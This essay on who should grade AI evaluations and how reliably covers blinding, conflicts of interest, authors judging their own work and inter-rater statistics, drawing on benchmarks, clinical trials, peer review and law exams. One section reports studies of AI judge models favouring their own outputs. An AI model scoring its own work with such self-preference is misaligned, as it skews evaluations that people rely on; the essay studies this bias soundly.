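Developers of an AI system have an interest in how it compares with its rivals. In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had three outsiders judge the system they had built to write surveys of academic literature. The evaluators were two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist. None was an author of the paper, a member of the authors' laboratory or part of a collaborating team, and none had helped develop the system, produce the surveys or run the automated evaluation.

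The evaluators ranked surveys on 30 topics. On 21 computer science topics, they compared the new system with AutoSurvey, an earlier survey-writing system, and with a simple system that drafts from the same database of papers without planning or review. On the other nine, they compared it only with the simple system.

Xu and colleagues removed the systems' names, labelled the surveys with letters that changed from topic to topic, and shuffled the order of the topics. A majority of the evaluators preferred the new system to the simple one on 27 of 30 topics, and to AutoSurvey on 19 of 21. All three evaluators agreed in 63 of the 72 comparisons.

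Despite the changing letters, the systems would have been easy to tell apart by length. The new system's surveys averaged 47 pages, the simple system's 14 and AutoSurvey's 112, so an evaluator who had read three or four sets could have guessed which surveys came from the same system. Evaluators still might not have known which system belonged to the authors, so the blinding had some value, but it could not make each ranking completely independent of the earlier ones.

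Xu and colleagues use "domain experts" to mean evaluators with research experience in language agents, natural language processing and related areas of AI, and in assessing academic surveys. They did not recruit a specialist for every topic, and the nine topics outside computer science included the discovery of battery materials. They also did not ask the evaluators to verify every technical claim.

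All three evaluators preferred the new system on every one of those nine topics. This may be because its surveys were much better. But readers who don't know the chemistry have to rely more on organisation, citations and figures, and the new system had strong figures while the simple one had almost none. Three such readers could agree completely and all miss the same technical mistake. A materials scientist would be more likely to notice it, even one who had worked with the authors.

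Outside judges are the best protection against bias from the developers' interest in the result, but they may know less about the subject. In a small field, almost every expert may have worked with someone on the team. The developers also choose the outside judges, who may feel some goodwill towards the people who invited them.

### Testing experts before they start

Keeping graders apart from the work doesn't show that they grade well. ByteDance, the company behind *Xpertbench*, tested its experts directly with its exam and trial task. At least one senior annotator from the field checked the trial work and, if it fell short, sent it back for revision or rejected it. ByteDance dropped people whose work was weak or inconsistent.

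The project drew on more than 1,000 experts, each with at least three years of practical experience. About 61% were affiliated with leading Chinese research institutions or elite specialist universities. Together, the experts held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences.

The trial, like AgenticVBench's calibration exercise, tests whether experts can turn what they know into a clear task, though the result depends heavily on what the senior annotators consider good work. ByteDance limited each expert to three tasks, which at least keeps one person's preferences from dominating the benchmark.

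AI models wrote the first drafts of the rubrics. The task author or another expert then developed them, and at least one more expert from the same field reviewed every criterion. Senior experts also spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

Next, a group of experts graded answers from only one model, GPT-5. They did not know where the answers came from, and they gave a reason for each yes-or-no verdict. A second, more senior group checked their work. An automated grader then scored the other models' answers, using these verdicts as a worked example for each task.

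ByteDance does not say whether the first group included the people who had written the tasks. If it did, they weren't grading their own work, because GPT-5 had written all the answers, but they may have been too generous to answers that resembled the reference answers they had supplied. The senior experts' check matters more here than in most benchmarks, where one lenient grader affects a few scores, because a lenient grade here becomes the example that guides the scoring of every later model on that task.

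### Film professionals

Several benchmarks for AI-generated video also recruit people from the film industry. Their graders compare or rate videos made by AI models, and no human editor submits a competing version, so a rule against grading one's own deliverables would not apply. The main questions are therefore who the graders are and how they learned to grade.

*Stable Cinemetrics* (Chatterjee, Entezari and colleagues, 2025) involved 84 film professionals, including cinematographers, editors, screenwriters and directors, who averaged 6.5 years in film production. It covered about 20,000 videos from 13 AI models.

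The team developed its criteria with others in the industry, including independent cinematographers and an Academy Award-winning visual effects artist. Together they identified 76 controls, such as shot size or light position. A professional screenwriter wrote the first prompts, and an AI model used them to produce many more.

Each question dealt with one control. For example, a grader might rate from 1 to 5 how well a video delivered the tight close-up specified in the prompt. Three people answered each question about each video, using a written guide to every control. They rated videos separately but saw them in pairs, because the team had found in trials that a second video on the screen helped graders use the middle of the scale more consistently.

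Even professional annotators could not reliably identify particular colour temperatures or camera sensitivity settings, such as ISO 800, from the finished video, so the team replaced exact values with broader ones. More experience would probably not have helped much, because many different combinations of light and camera settings can produce the same picture.

Chatterjee and colleagues don't mention an entrance exam or hidden model names in their description of the annotation. Two other projects report blind comparisons. In *WanPE* (2026), a study of tools that expand a short request into a detailed prompt for a video model, 60 experts from screenwriting, directing, cinematography and related fields compared pairs of videos without knowing which tool had written each prompt.

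*MSAVBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots and sound, had 30 experts compare 16 models. Each expert judged 40 pairs of anonymous videos, shown in random order. That makes 1,200 judgements, or about ten for each pair of models if the project spread them evenly. A separate group of ten experts judged finer points such as whether the story made sense.

The six "domain experts" who designed the categories and prompts for *MSAVBench* were full-time researchers in AI-generated media, with graduate degrees in computer vision, multimedia or audio signal processing. They would be good at spotting a flickering face, but a film editor might be better at judging whether a cut was a mistake.

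Film professionals helped design *FilmBench* (2026) but did no grading for it. Its developers worked with directors and teachers from the Beijing Film Academy and with a film studio. Professional directors chose clips from award-winning films, and the developers worked backwards from the clips to write the prompts. An automated grader produces the scores. Its ranking of models closely matches a human ranking, with a correlation of 0.95 for nine models that work from text and 0.96 for seven that also use reference material.

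*EvalVerse* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) organised its criteria around the stages of professional film-making and trained an automated grader on a large set of human judgements, which it describes as distilled from experts. Neither project's abstract says how many people supplied the human judgements, what jobs they held or how they trained.

This gap makes the claims of expertise harder to interpret, because a director can write an excellent checklist that an inexperienced grader applies badly. If the automated grader learns from those answers, it will also learn the mistakes, and a close match with the human ranking would not reveal them.

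Experience in film may also be too broad a qualification for some work. *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video* (2026), a study of AI-made advertisements, argues that adverts need their own criteria because they use some editing techniques that are less common in films. Adverts also have to present a coherent message and brand. A feature film editor could therefore pass every screening test above and still not be suited to grading a car advert.

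### Comparing the procedures

The five most detailed accounts differ most in who grades and in what information they give about conflicts. "Not mentioned" means the project's description of its recruitment and grading does not cover the point.

| | *GDPval* | *Xpertbench* | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Chatterjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Professionals from 44 occupations | Over 1,000 practitioners and researchers | Authors and contributors, plus separate professional raters | Three outside researchers | 84 film professionals |
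| Screening | Experience, interview, background check, quiz | Experience, exam, trial task | Professional experience, for the raters | Research experience, no ties to the team | Experience in film production |
| Calibration | Training course | Training and reviewed trial work | Eight practice outputs, for the raters | Written instructions | Written guide to each control |
| Who writes tasks | Experts, from their own work | Experts, from their own work | The team, with AI help | The team | A screenwriter and an AI model |
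| Who reviews tasks | Mostly promoted authors | Other experts in the field | Panellists who did not adapt the task | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who grades | Additional experts | Experts for one model, then an AI grader | Programs and an AI grader, with raters checking a sample | The outsiders, alongside AI graders | The film professionals |
| Blinded | Yes, but style could reveal the model | Yes, for the expert grading | Yes, for the raters | Yes, but length could reveal the system | Not mentioned |
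| Own-work rule | Not mentioned, but graders were additional experts | Not mentioned | Yes, for task review | Covered by a ban on any role in the project | Not mentioned |

The projects wrote all of these descriptions themselves. Researchers often leave out routine details, so a missing entry does not show that a project skipped a safeguard. OpenAI, for example, may well have had a written ban on grading one's own work and thought it too obvious to mention. People may also not have always followed a stated rule. For example, a coordinator could have sent an editor the wrong file.

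The descriptions are better evidence of what a project set out to do, and they are most useful when they include details outsiders can check or question. For example, the page counts from Xu and colleagues reveal a weakness in their blinding, and OpenAI's remarks about em dashes reveal one in the blinding for *GDPval*.

Projects could give each expert a code and publish the codes of the people who wrote, reviewed, produced and graded each item. Anyone could then check, without knowing the experts' names, whether one person had held roles that the rules keep separate. Liu and colleagues already log the verdicts and corrections from their task review, so adding the codes would take little extra work.

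## Experiments on judging one's own work

Having different experts make and grade the work requires more of them, and they are scarce, so it matters how badly people judge their own work. In an ideal experiment, twenty editors would each grade their own trailer, strangers would grade the same trailers, and the difference between the two sets of scores would measure the bias. Repeating the experiment with a prize for the best score would show how much self-interest adds to the bias.

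The closest studies come from German law exams, clinical trials, academic peer review and AI models that grade their own answers. None tests the own-work rule directly. Each bears on one or two of the reasons for the rule (interest, familiarity and shared taste), but usually doesn't separate them from other factors.

### Task authors as graders in German law

The study closest to AI evaluation practice is in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning. It includes 15 new exam-style cases. Each gives the facts of a dispute, and the answer is a written analysis that names a legal rule, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and reaches a result.

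Participants, mostly law students, had two hours for each case. Some could use statutes, legal databases and the internet, while others could also use AI tools. For the grading study, the team took three solutions to each case: one by a person without AI, one by a person with AI, and one by an AI system alone. To avoid unusually strong or weak human work, the team chose the participant whose expertise was closest to the median for people working in that area of law, with or without AI respectively.

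Each of these 45 solutions got four reviews: one from the case's author, who knew where the solution came from, and three from graders who did not. Every reviewer used the same rubric, which has ten criteria and a maximum of 100 points, with 50 needed to pass.

The team had only seven graders, and it separated the roles of case author and blind grader by area of law. Two people who wrote criminal-law cases also worked as blind graders, but only on civil and public law. Nobody graded the same solution in both roles.

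Nagl and colleagues left the 45 author reviews out of their reliability figures because authors "have privileged knowledge of the intended solution". They used these reviews separately, so the authors' grades can still be compared with those of other reviewers.

The published averages give a rough answer for the human solutions. Across all four reviews, AI-assisted solutions averaged 65.4 points and unaided ones 50.7, a gap of 14.7. The three blind reviews alone gave a gap of 13.6. The authors' own gap must therefore have been about

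(4 × 14.7) − (3 × 13.6) = 18.0 points

The authors, who knew which solutions had AI help, separated the two groups by about four points more than the blind graders did. That difference could easily be chance. The highest and lowest scores from three blind graders on the same solution were typically 24 points apart, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap the blind graders found between the groups runs from −1.2 to 29.5 points.

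If the difference is real, hostility to AI doesn't explain it, because that would have narrowed the gap. The authors may have graded AI-assisted work higher because they expected it to be better. They may also have noticed mistakes in the unaided solutions that other graders missed, since Nagl and colleagues describe them as the most legally expert people on the roster. Authors knew more than blind graders about the case, the solution's origin, and the law. Having authors grade without knowing the origin would remove one of these differences with little extra effort.

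Nagl and colleagues also used the author reviews to test an automated grader. They measured how often its score was at least as close to the author's score as a human grader's was. This happened about 55% of the time on human-written solutions and 47% on AI-written ones. When they used the other blind graders' scores for comparison instead, the figures were 62% and 41%. In both comparisons, the automated grader passed the team's test for replacing a human on human-written solutions and failed it on AI-written ones. However, a test with five blind graders is too small to settle much.

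These results concern familiarity with a task. The task authors had not written any of the solutions and had no obvious stake in a particular one doing well. *BenGER* therefore provides little evidence about how Mara would grade her own trailer, but it is directly relevant to whether the person who wrote her brief should grade the trailer. The data do not clearly show that task authors distort the scores, but they are too limited to rule it out, so it seems sensible to collect those authors' grades and report them separately, as Nagl and colleagues did.

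### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows who received the new treatment. This is a cleaner way to measure how that knowledge affects an assessor's judgment, because differences between patients can't explain a difference between the two sets of results.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues published reviews of such trials in 2012 and 2013. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, a later study of trials in general medical journals, reports that earlier reviews found unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by between 27% and 68%, depending on the type of outcome. If blinded assessors measured a 10-point improvement in a symptom score, an exaggeration of 68% would make it nearly 17 points.

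*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found unblinded assessors tended to overrate the treated patients rather than underrate the others. This looks more like hope for the new treatment than general carelessness about scoring, and an assessor can feel that hope without a financial stake.

*Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that knowing the treatment is unlikely to bias a count of deaths, but that there is evidence of exaggeration for subjective outcomes. A trailer's rubric contains both kinds of outcome. Checking whether the file lasts 60 seconds is like counting deaths, while judging whether the story makes sense is more like a doctor judging a patient's mood.

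Patients who report their own symptoms are closer to people who grade their own work. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with patients who did not know. For subjective outcomes, unblinded patients also appear to cause more bias than unblinded assessors do. But part of this difference may be real, because expecting to feel better can make a patient feel better, whereas Mara's hopes for her trailer don't change its quality.

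By contrast, a larger study from 2020, MetaBLIND, compared blinded trials with unblinded ones and found little evidence that the unblinded trials reported bigger effects on average. Studies that compare trials in this way have had mixed results, however. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites one, covering 228 meta-analyses, that found exaggerated effects where patients and research teams knew the treatment.

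The two designs could give different answers even if both were carried out well. Unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in many other ways, such as size, funding and the disease under study, which can hide a bias or look like one. Comparing two assessors within a trial avoids this problem. But researchers who use two sets of assessors probably do so when they already suspect that judgement will be unreliable. The within-trial figures may therefore describe the worst cases, and the MetaBLIND average may include many outcomes that are hard to misjudge.

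For creative work, the within-trial figures seem the better guide to what can go wrong, because much of the grading is subjective. But the direction of the bias doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Assessors in medicine mostly want the new treatment to succeed, whereas some graders of an AI system may hope it fails and others may hope it does well. A pool with both kinds of grader could have an average bias near zero and still produce unreliable scores for individual trailers.

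These trials test something like interest, broadly meaning a desire for a particular result. They support blinding more than the own-work rule, since an assessor can be biased without having made the work being assessed. They don't test shared taste, and they test familiarity only where the unblinded assessor had also treated the patient.

### Authors' expectations for their own papers

Peer review offers a much larger sample of people judging work that is truly theirs. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of authors who submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS conference. A few days after the deadline, before anyone had seen a review, the researchers asked each author how likely their paper was to be accepted.

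Researchers who had submitted papers to a conference were asked to estimate the chance that their own papers would be accepted. They were told that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Their median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions that year.

Authors' estimates of their chance of acceptance matched the real acceptance rates quite well up to 35%. Above that, the estimates were uninformative, so authors who said 90% did no better than authors who said 50%. More than one answer in twenty put the chance at 100%.

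Experience helped only a little. Rastogi and colleagues scored authors' predictions by average squared error, where lower is better. If a quarter of papers are accepted and every author predicts a 25% chance, the error is 0.19. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review other papers scored 0.36, and the more senior group invited to oversee reviewers scored 0.33. Even people who had made many such decisions would have done far better by predicting the acceptance rate for every paper.

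The organisers promised that reviewers would never see the answers and that the answers would not affect decisions, so authors gained nothing from a high estimate, though one who feared a leak still had a reason to sound confident. The survey therefore mainly tests the effect of familiarity, along with any pride authors take in their work.

Predicting whether a paper will be accepted isn't quite a test of grading, since an author could judge the paper correctly and still misjudge the reviewers. But authors mostly expected the reviewers to agree with them. In 93% of cases where they compared two of their own papers, they expected the one they considered better to have the higher chance of acceptance.

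Authors whose papers were later accepted gave 27% of the answers, close to the overall acceptance rate, so the results don't come from an unusually weak set of papers. But only about a quarter of those asked replied, and confident authors may have been more willing to reply.

The gap between 70% and 26% shouldn't be converted into rubric points, because acceptance at NeurIPS depends on how a paper compares with thousands of others that its authors can't see. An editor with a list of yes-or-no items has much less room for optimism, at least on items about title cards and running time. Warnings and experience are probably weak protection against optimism in both cases. The NeurIPS authors had the base rate in front of them when they answered and were still too optimistic, so telling Mara to be objective about her own trailer is unlikely to be enough.

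### Whether authors' rankings still carry information

Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution. Ranking removes most of the effect of general optimism, because an author who overrates all their papers can still put them in the right order.

The rankings were moderately informative. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings. The authors may have been right in some of those cases, because the conference's decisions were noisy. When two committees independently reviewed a tenth of the NeurIPS papers, they reached different decisions on 23% of them.

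Co-authors also disagreed with each other, ranking the same pair of joint papers differently 32% of the time. Both knew the papers well, so familiarity with the work evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view.

Another machine learning conference, ICML, tested whether such rankings could improve its scores. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) used a method called the Isotonic Mechanism, which takes the reviewers' average scores for one author's papers and makes the smallest change, measured by squared distance, so that they follow the author's ranking.

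Suppose reviewers give an author's papers A, B and C scores of 6, 4 and 5, and the author ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. The scores for B and C contradict the ranking, so the method changes both to 4.5 and leaves A at 6. The total stays at 15, so an author can shift points between their own papers but can't raise their average.

The experiment covered 1,342 rankings and 2,592 submissions. The adjusted scores had a smaller average squared error than the raw scores, and the improvement grew with the number of papers an author had ranked. Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so any such error is measured against a stand-in for it. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), an earlier analysis of the ICML rankings, used the scores of reviewers who said they were confident. These reviewers can be wrong, but their errors are unlikely to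 match the authors' errors.

Rastogi and colleagues object that the method treats the author's ranking as a gold standard, which is hard to defend when co-authors disagree a third of the time. The objection is fair in theory, but in practice an imperfect ranking can improve a noisy score as long as it is right more often than chance.

A more serious concern is that authors might not rank their papers honestly. These rankings were part of an experiment, but if rankings counted, an author might use them to push one paper over the acceptance line at another's expense. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* cites a proof that authors do best by ranking truthfully, but only under certain conditions.

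An AI evaluation could borrow the idea. If Mara cuts trailers for three films, the project could ask which she considers her best without letting her score any of them. Her answer would not change her average score, so it could not inflate the human baseline or make it more accurate. It would help only where the project compares people and AI task by task.

### AI models as judges of their own output

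AI models make it much easier to study self-grading, because researchers can have every model judge its own work and every other model's. A model earns no fee for a high score, so these studies mostly provide evidence about how familiarity and shared taste affect grading.

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng stated an early result in the title of their 2024 paper, "LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations". LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Later researchers have more carefully distinguished favouring one's own work from correctly noticing that it is better.

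A small example shows the difficulty. Model A gives its own essay 8 and model B's essay 6. This looks like bias, but if every other judge also prefers A's essay by two points, A has simply judged correctly. The useful quantity is how much more A favours its own essay than the other judges do:

self-preference = (A's score for A − A's score for B) − (others' score for A − others' score for B)

In this case it is (8 − 6) − (8 − 6), which is zero.

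Researchers have tried several ways to establish how good the judged work is. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), some use tasks with checkable answers, where a judge that prefers its own wrong answer has clearly made a mistake. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared a judge with three other AI models that served as the standard, and found that the judge's self-preference depended partly on the style of the responses and on the data used in its later training. The weakness of this approach is that the three models have preferences too.

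On a hard problem, a weak judge may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, so a vote for its own wrong answer does not by itself show self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes to measure self-preference as how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer, minus how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Editors could be tested the same way, since Mara may miss a plot hole in her trailer because it is hers, or because she would miss it in anybody's.

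Controlling for quality can make apparent self-preference disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections that they and other models had made, and the raw scores seemed to show self-preference. But nearly every judge ranked the selections by Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest apparent preference, among the best. Two other judges gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad.

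Without those two judges, there was no sign of self-preference, and the remaining judges were if anything harsher on the originality of their own selections. An analysis that included all ten judges and let the degree of bias vary between them also found no significant effect. The paper's title refers to a different problem, which is that telling a judge whose work is being judged can itself bias the score.

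*BenGER* provides another check, because five of its six AI judges also wrote solutions to the legal cases. Nagl and colleagues publish the average score that each judge gave to each of 12 AI systems. For each of the five, the table below takes the judge's score for its own solutions and subtracts its average score for all 12 systems. It then compares this difference with the same difference for the other five judges scoring those solutions. The comparison adjusts for the quality of the solutions and for how lenient each judge is in general.

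| Judge | Own solutions, against the judge's average | Same solutions, according to the other five judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +3.4 | −3.5 | +7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +16.9 | +13.0 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.9 | +16.1 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +11.8 | +10.9 | +1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.8 | +3.5 | −1 |

Four of the five judges scored their own work higher than the other judges did, and the average difference across all five was about three points. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4-mini, the judge that produced the benchmark's main results. It ranked itself sixth of 12, while the other judges ranked it seventh or eighth. That would hardly affect someone's choice of the best legal AI, but it could affect a choice between two cheap ones.

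This is still weak evidence that a judge favours its own work. Some judges spread their scores more widely than others, which can by itself enlarge the difference for a system near the top. More importantly, differences just as large appear when a judge has no connection to the work. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about seven points. GPT-5.4-mini may likewise have given higher scores to a certain style of legal analysis, which its own solutions had.

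If so, the cause is shared preferences, and barring a model from grading its own work would only partly solve the problem. The studies that *Who Judges Matters* reviews suggest the same. Some found that judges favour models from their own family, even when they grade with a rubric. Another found that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of who built those models. Others link self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text, so a judge might also favour another model's work if its style is like the judge's own. A panel of models from different companies would help only if their preferences differed.

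*GDPval* reports that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts less often on the company's stronger models. This lower agreement is sometimes hard to distinguish from self-preference, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader was too generous to those models or too harsh. A figure that showed the direction of the grader's errors would be more useful.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a more direct result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Recent models, tested on tasks from Epoch's own work, preferred their own output to better human work, so quality can't explain the preference. But the models might have preferred another AI system's output just as much, which would suggest a bias toward AI work in general. That would be worse for an evaluation that compares people with AI, because replacing one AI judge with another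 would not remove the bias.

### The case for using what makers know

The best argument for letting makers grade their own work is that they know things about it that nobody else does. Mara knows how long each cut took. She also knows that the film has no usable shot of the ferry leaving, so it wasn't careless to leave one out of the trailer. A grader with only an hour may mark her down for making the only good choice available.

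*PaperBench*, a 2025 benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce machine learning papers, developed its rubrics with the papers' authors. An outsider can read a paper and list its experiments, but the authors know which ones matter most to its argument and which details the published text leaves out. A rubric written without their help might give as much credit for copying a minor chart as for reproducing the central result.

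The authors could help with the rubrics without having to score anyone's work. Makers can contribute their knowledge before grading, through the brief and the rubric, or between the first and final scores, through a written explanation. *BenGER* uses the brief and rubric. Its graders didn't know where each solution came from, but their rubric was based on a reference solution, so they had much of what the author knew about the intended answer.

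At NeurIPS, authors see the first reviews and may answer them, and reviewers can then change their scores before the conference decides. Authors can correct misunderstandings but do not vote. They can also learn from the exchange. In the survey by Rastogi and colleagues, about half of the authors' responses after the reviews reported a changed opinion of their own paper. Among responses about rejected papers, over 30% reported a more favourable opinion. The authors already knew their papers thoroughly, so they had evidently been missing something that an outsider could supply.

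Written explanations are harder to use when an evaluation compares people with AI. A note from Mara about the missing ferry shot would reveal to graders that a person made the trailer. The AI system could also supply a note, but then graders would be judging the notes as well as the trailers, and current AI systems write persuasive notes. It would be safer to put facts about the footage in the brief, where every producer and grader can read them.

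When the maker of a work also writes the rubric, the rubric can spread the maker's taste to every grader. If Mara writes the items, "the trailer opens on the water" may look like a neutral requirement to her, but strangers who apply it honestly will reward trailers that resemble hers. The own-work rule doesn't prevent this, because she hasn't graded anything. Similarly, a paper's author could write a rubric that requires the original method when another would reproduce the result equally well.

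Under the *BenGER* rubric, graders use the reference solution as the benchmark but must give comparable credit to other defensible solutions that fit the facts and are soundly reasoned. They must also not punish one mistake twice when later steps follow from it. These rules leave some judgement to the grader, which probably makes scores less uniform, but a stricter rubric would reward solutions for resembling the reference author's.

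Rubrics also leave out what editors know only by feel, so the graders should include experienced editors. Theo has that kind of knowledge too. Most of what Mara alone knows is what she intended and how much effort it took, and a viewer of the trailer knows neither.

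## How far graders agree: experts, non-experts and automated graders

Mara can't grade her own trailer, so someone else has to, and her score may depend on who does. Projects check this by having several people grade the same work and measuring how closely their grades match, which is called inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but two graders can agree on most items while rarely spotting the same faults.

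### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose Theo and another editor, Ines, answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no rubric items about a batch of trailers. Each answers yes on 95% of the items, and they agree on 97%.

| | Ines says yes | Ines says no |
|---|---|---|
| Theo says yes | 935 | 15 |
| Theo says no | 15 | 35 |

They would have agreed often even without watching the trailers. If each had said yes at random 95% of the time, both would have said yes on 90.25% of the items and no on 0.25%, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

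kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Theo and Ines had each said yes half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94. Agreement rates like AgenticVBench's 96% to 98% could therefore correspond to very different kappas, depending on how often the graders said yes.

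At least one of the two editors failed 65 items, and both failed only 35 of those, or 54%. Failed items separate a weak trailer from a good one, so the 54% is a better measure than the 97% of whether graders notice the same faults.

With more than two graders, even percentage agreement can be defined in more than one way. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) describes a benchmark in which at least three experts judge each item, and items with less than 60% agreement don't count towards the main results. Suppose three experts choose between two trailers and split two to one. The item would count if agreement means the share of experts who sided with the majority (67%), but not if it means the share of pairs of experts who chose alike (33%). Under the first definition, every item judged by three experts would count, because at least two of them must pick the same trailer.

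### When the statistics mislead

Kappa can be very low even when graders mostly agree. *TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) gives an invented example to illustrate its software for checking short factual statements that AI systems extract from text. Three raters score four statements from 0 to 10. They agree closely on three statements but give the remaining one scores of 3, 9 and 10. The kappa is −0.32, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

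Their version of kappa suits scores on a scale. It squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of seven points counts 49 times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the average squared gap between raters on the same statement with the average for two scores drawn at random from the whole pool:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement) = 1 − (7.67 / 5.82) ≈ −0.32

Chance disagreement is small because 11 of the 12 scores lie between 7 and 10, so the one large gap outweighs everything else. If the rater who gave the 3 had given a 9, all three raters would have been within about a point of each other on every statement, but kappa would still have risen only to about 0.42. When items are nearly equal in quality, even tiny gaps between raters are large relative to the differences between items. Lamichhane and Yue also warn that a kappa value based on four items is unstable.

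A project whose trailers are mostly good could raise its kappa by adding a few very bad ones that everyone fails, though its graders would be no better at judging the others. Readers could see this if the project published the full table of answers alongside kappa.

Dropping disputed items inflates both percent agreement and kappa. Suppose two graders toss coins to grade 100 items and agree on 50. If the project removes the other 50 as ambiguous, agreement on the remaining items is 100% and kappa is 1, even though neither grader looked at the items. Two new graders tossing coins for the same 50 items would agree on about 25.

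Dropping truly ambiguous items can improve a rubric but, as with AgenticVBench, only new grading can show how closely graders agree on the rest.

### How far experts differ on the same work

German law exams show how much experts differ when nobody has calibrated them. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), had 23 people each grade ten of 15 students' answers to the same beginners' exam in administrative law, for 230 grades in total. Nearly all the graders had a doctorate in law, were working on one, or had done well in a state exam. Hufeld gave them the facts of the case and a suggested solution, and asked them to grade as they normally would.

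German law grades run from 0 to 18, and 4 is the lowest pass. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart. The most disputed answer received grades ranging from 4 to 14. Four answers had a failing average, but 27 of the 61 grades for them were passes.

The gap between the highest and lowest grades from 15 or 16 graders overstates how far two of them would typically differ. About one in three of all possible pairs of graders in Hufeld's data were at least three points apart, the gap at which Bavaria's state law exam brings in another grader.

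Some graders were stricter than others. Two of them used a similar spread of grades, but their averages were about four points apart. A project could correct for that by adjusting each person's scores. Hufeld also found many differences over particular answers, which would be harder to correct for. Of all the graders, one gave the lowest grade to two answers and the joint highest to another.

Hufeld also calculated an intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers. The published coefficients match three sets of five answers:

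| Answers | Range of average grades | Typical variance among graders | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.8 to 8.9 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 6 to 10 | 3.0 to 14.1 | 3.4 | 0.86 |
| 11 to 15 | 3.5 to 8.7 | 4.1 | 0.50 |

Graders disagreed about as much over the second set of answers as over the first, although Hufeld suggests they agreed more on the second. The second set has a much higher coefficient mainly because it contains one outstanding answer and two very weak ones. Adding dreadful trailers raises kappa in the same way.

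Calibration and a shared rubric would probably have brought these graders closer together, but this isn't guaranteed. If the spread in Hufeld's data is typical, the highest and lowest marks from three of those graders would usually differ by about 17% of the scale. In *BenGER*, the marks from three blind graders who shared a rubric typically differed by 24% of the scale. The two studies used different exams and scales, so the comparison is rough.

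Ordinary exam records are harder to interpret. University Post's *Wide disparities at University of Copenhagen law exams revealed* covers grades from more than 700 law examiners and reports differences of up to five grade points between examiners on the same exam. The examiners apparently graded different students, so some of the difference may reflect how well the students did.

The same difficulty appears when each deliverable has only one grader. In *Bespoke*, Puech, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns a university lecture transcript into a new video for a particular industry. Their 25 reviewers, including online-course instructors, teaching assistants and doctoral researchers, scored 92 videos, with one reviewer per video. None had written or assisted on the original lectures they scored.

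About 35% of the residual variance in the overall score came from the reviewer. Scores ran from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 0.85, which implies a standard deviation of about half a point between reviewers. A fairly lenient reviewer and a fairly strict one would differ by about a point, the gap between "comparable to a standard MOOC lecture" (a MOOC is a free online course) and the next level up.

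Some of that 35% may not be leniency, because reviewers saw different videos on topics matched to their knowledge. The other 65% doesn't show how well they would have agreed about any particular video. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that they have no agreement statistic. They used one reviewer per video to cover more lectures, which is sensible for estimating average quality. They also widened their margins of error to allow for differences between reviewers, and they estimate that the 92 reviews carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Having a second person review even 15 of the videos would have shown much more about the reviewers with little extra work.

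### Whether expertise changes the verdict

Experts are worth their higher cost if they reach better verdicts than other people, or at least different ones. An early sign that they might came from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators re-examine translations that crowd workers had already scored for a research competition. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals' scores better than the crowd workers did.

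The professionals also marked individual errors and could see the whole document, so expertise may not explain all of the difference. But it probably matters, because a fluent translation can mean the opposite of the original, and a reader who judges mainly by fluency may not notice.

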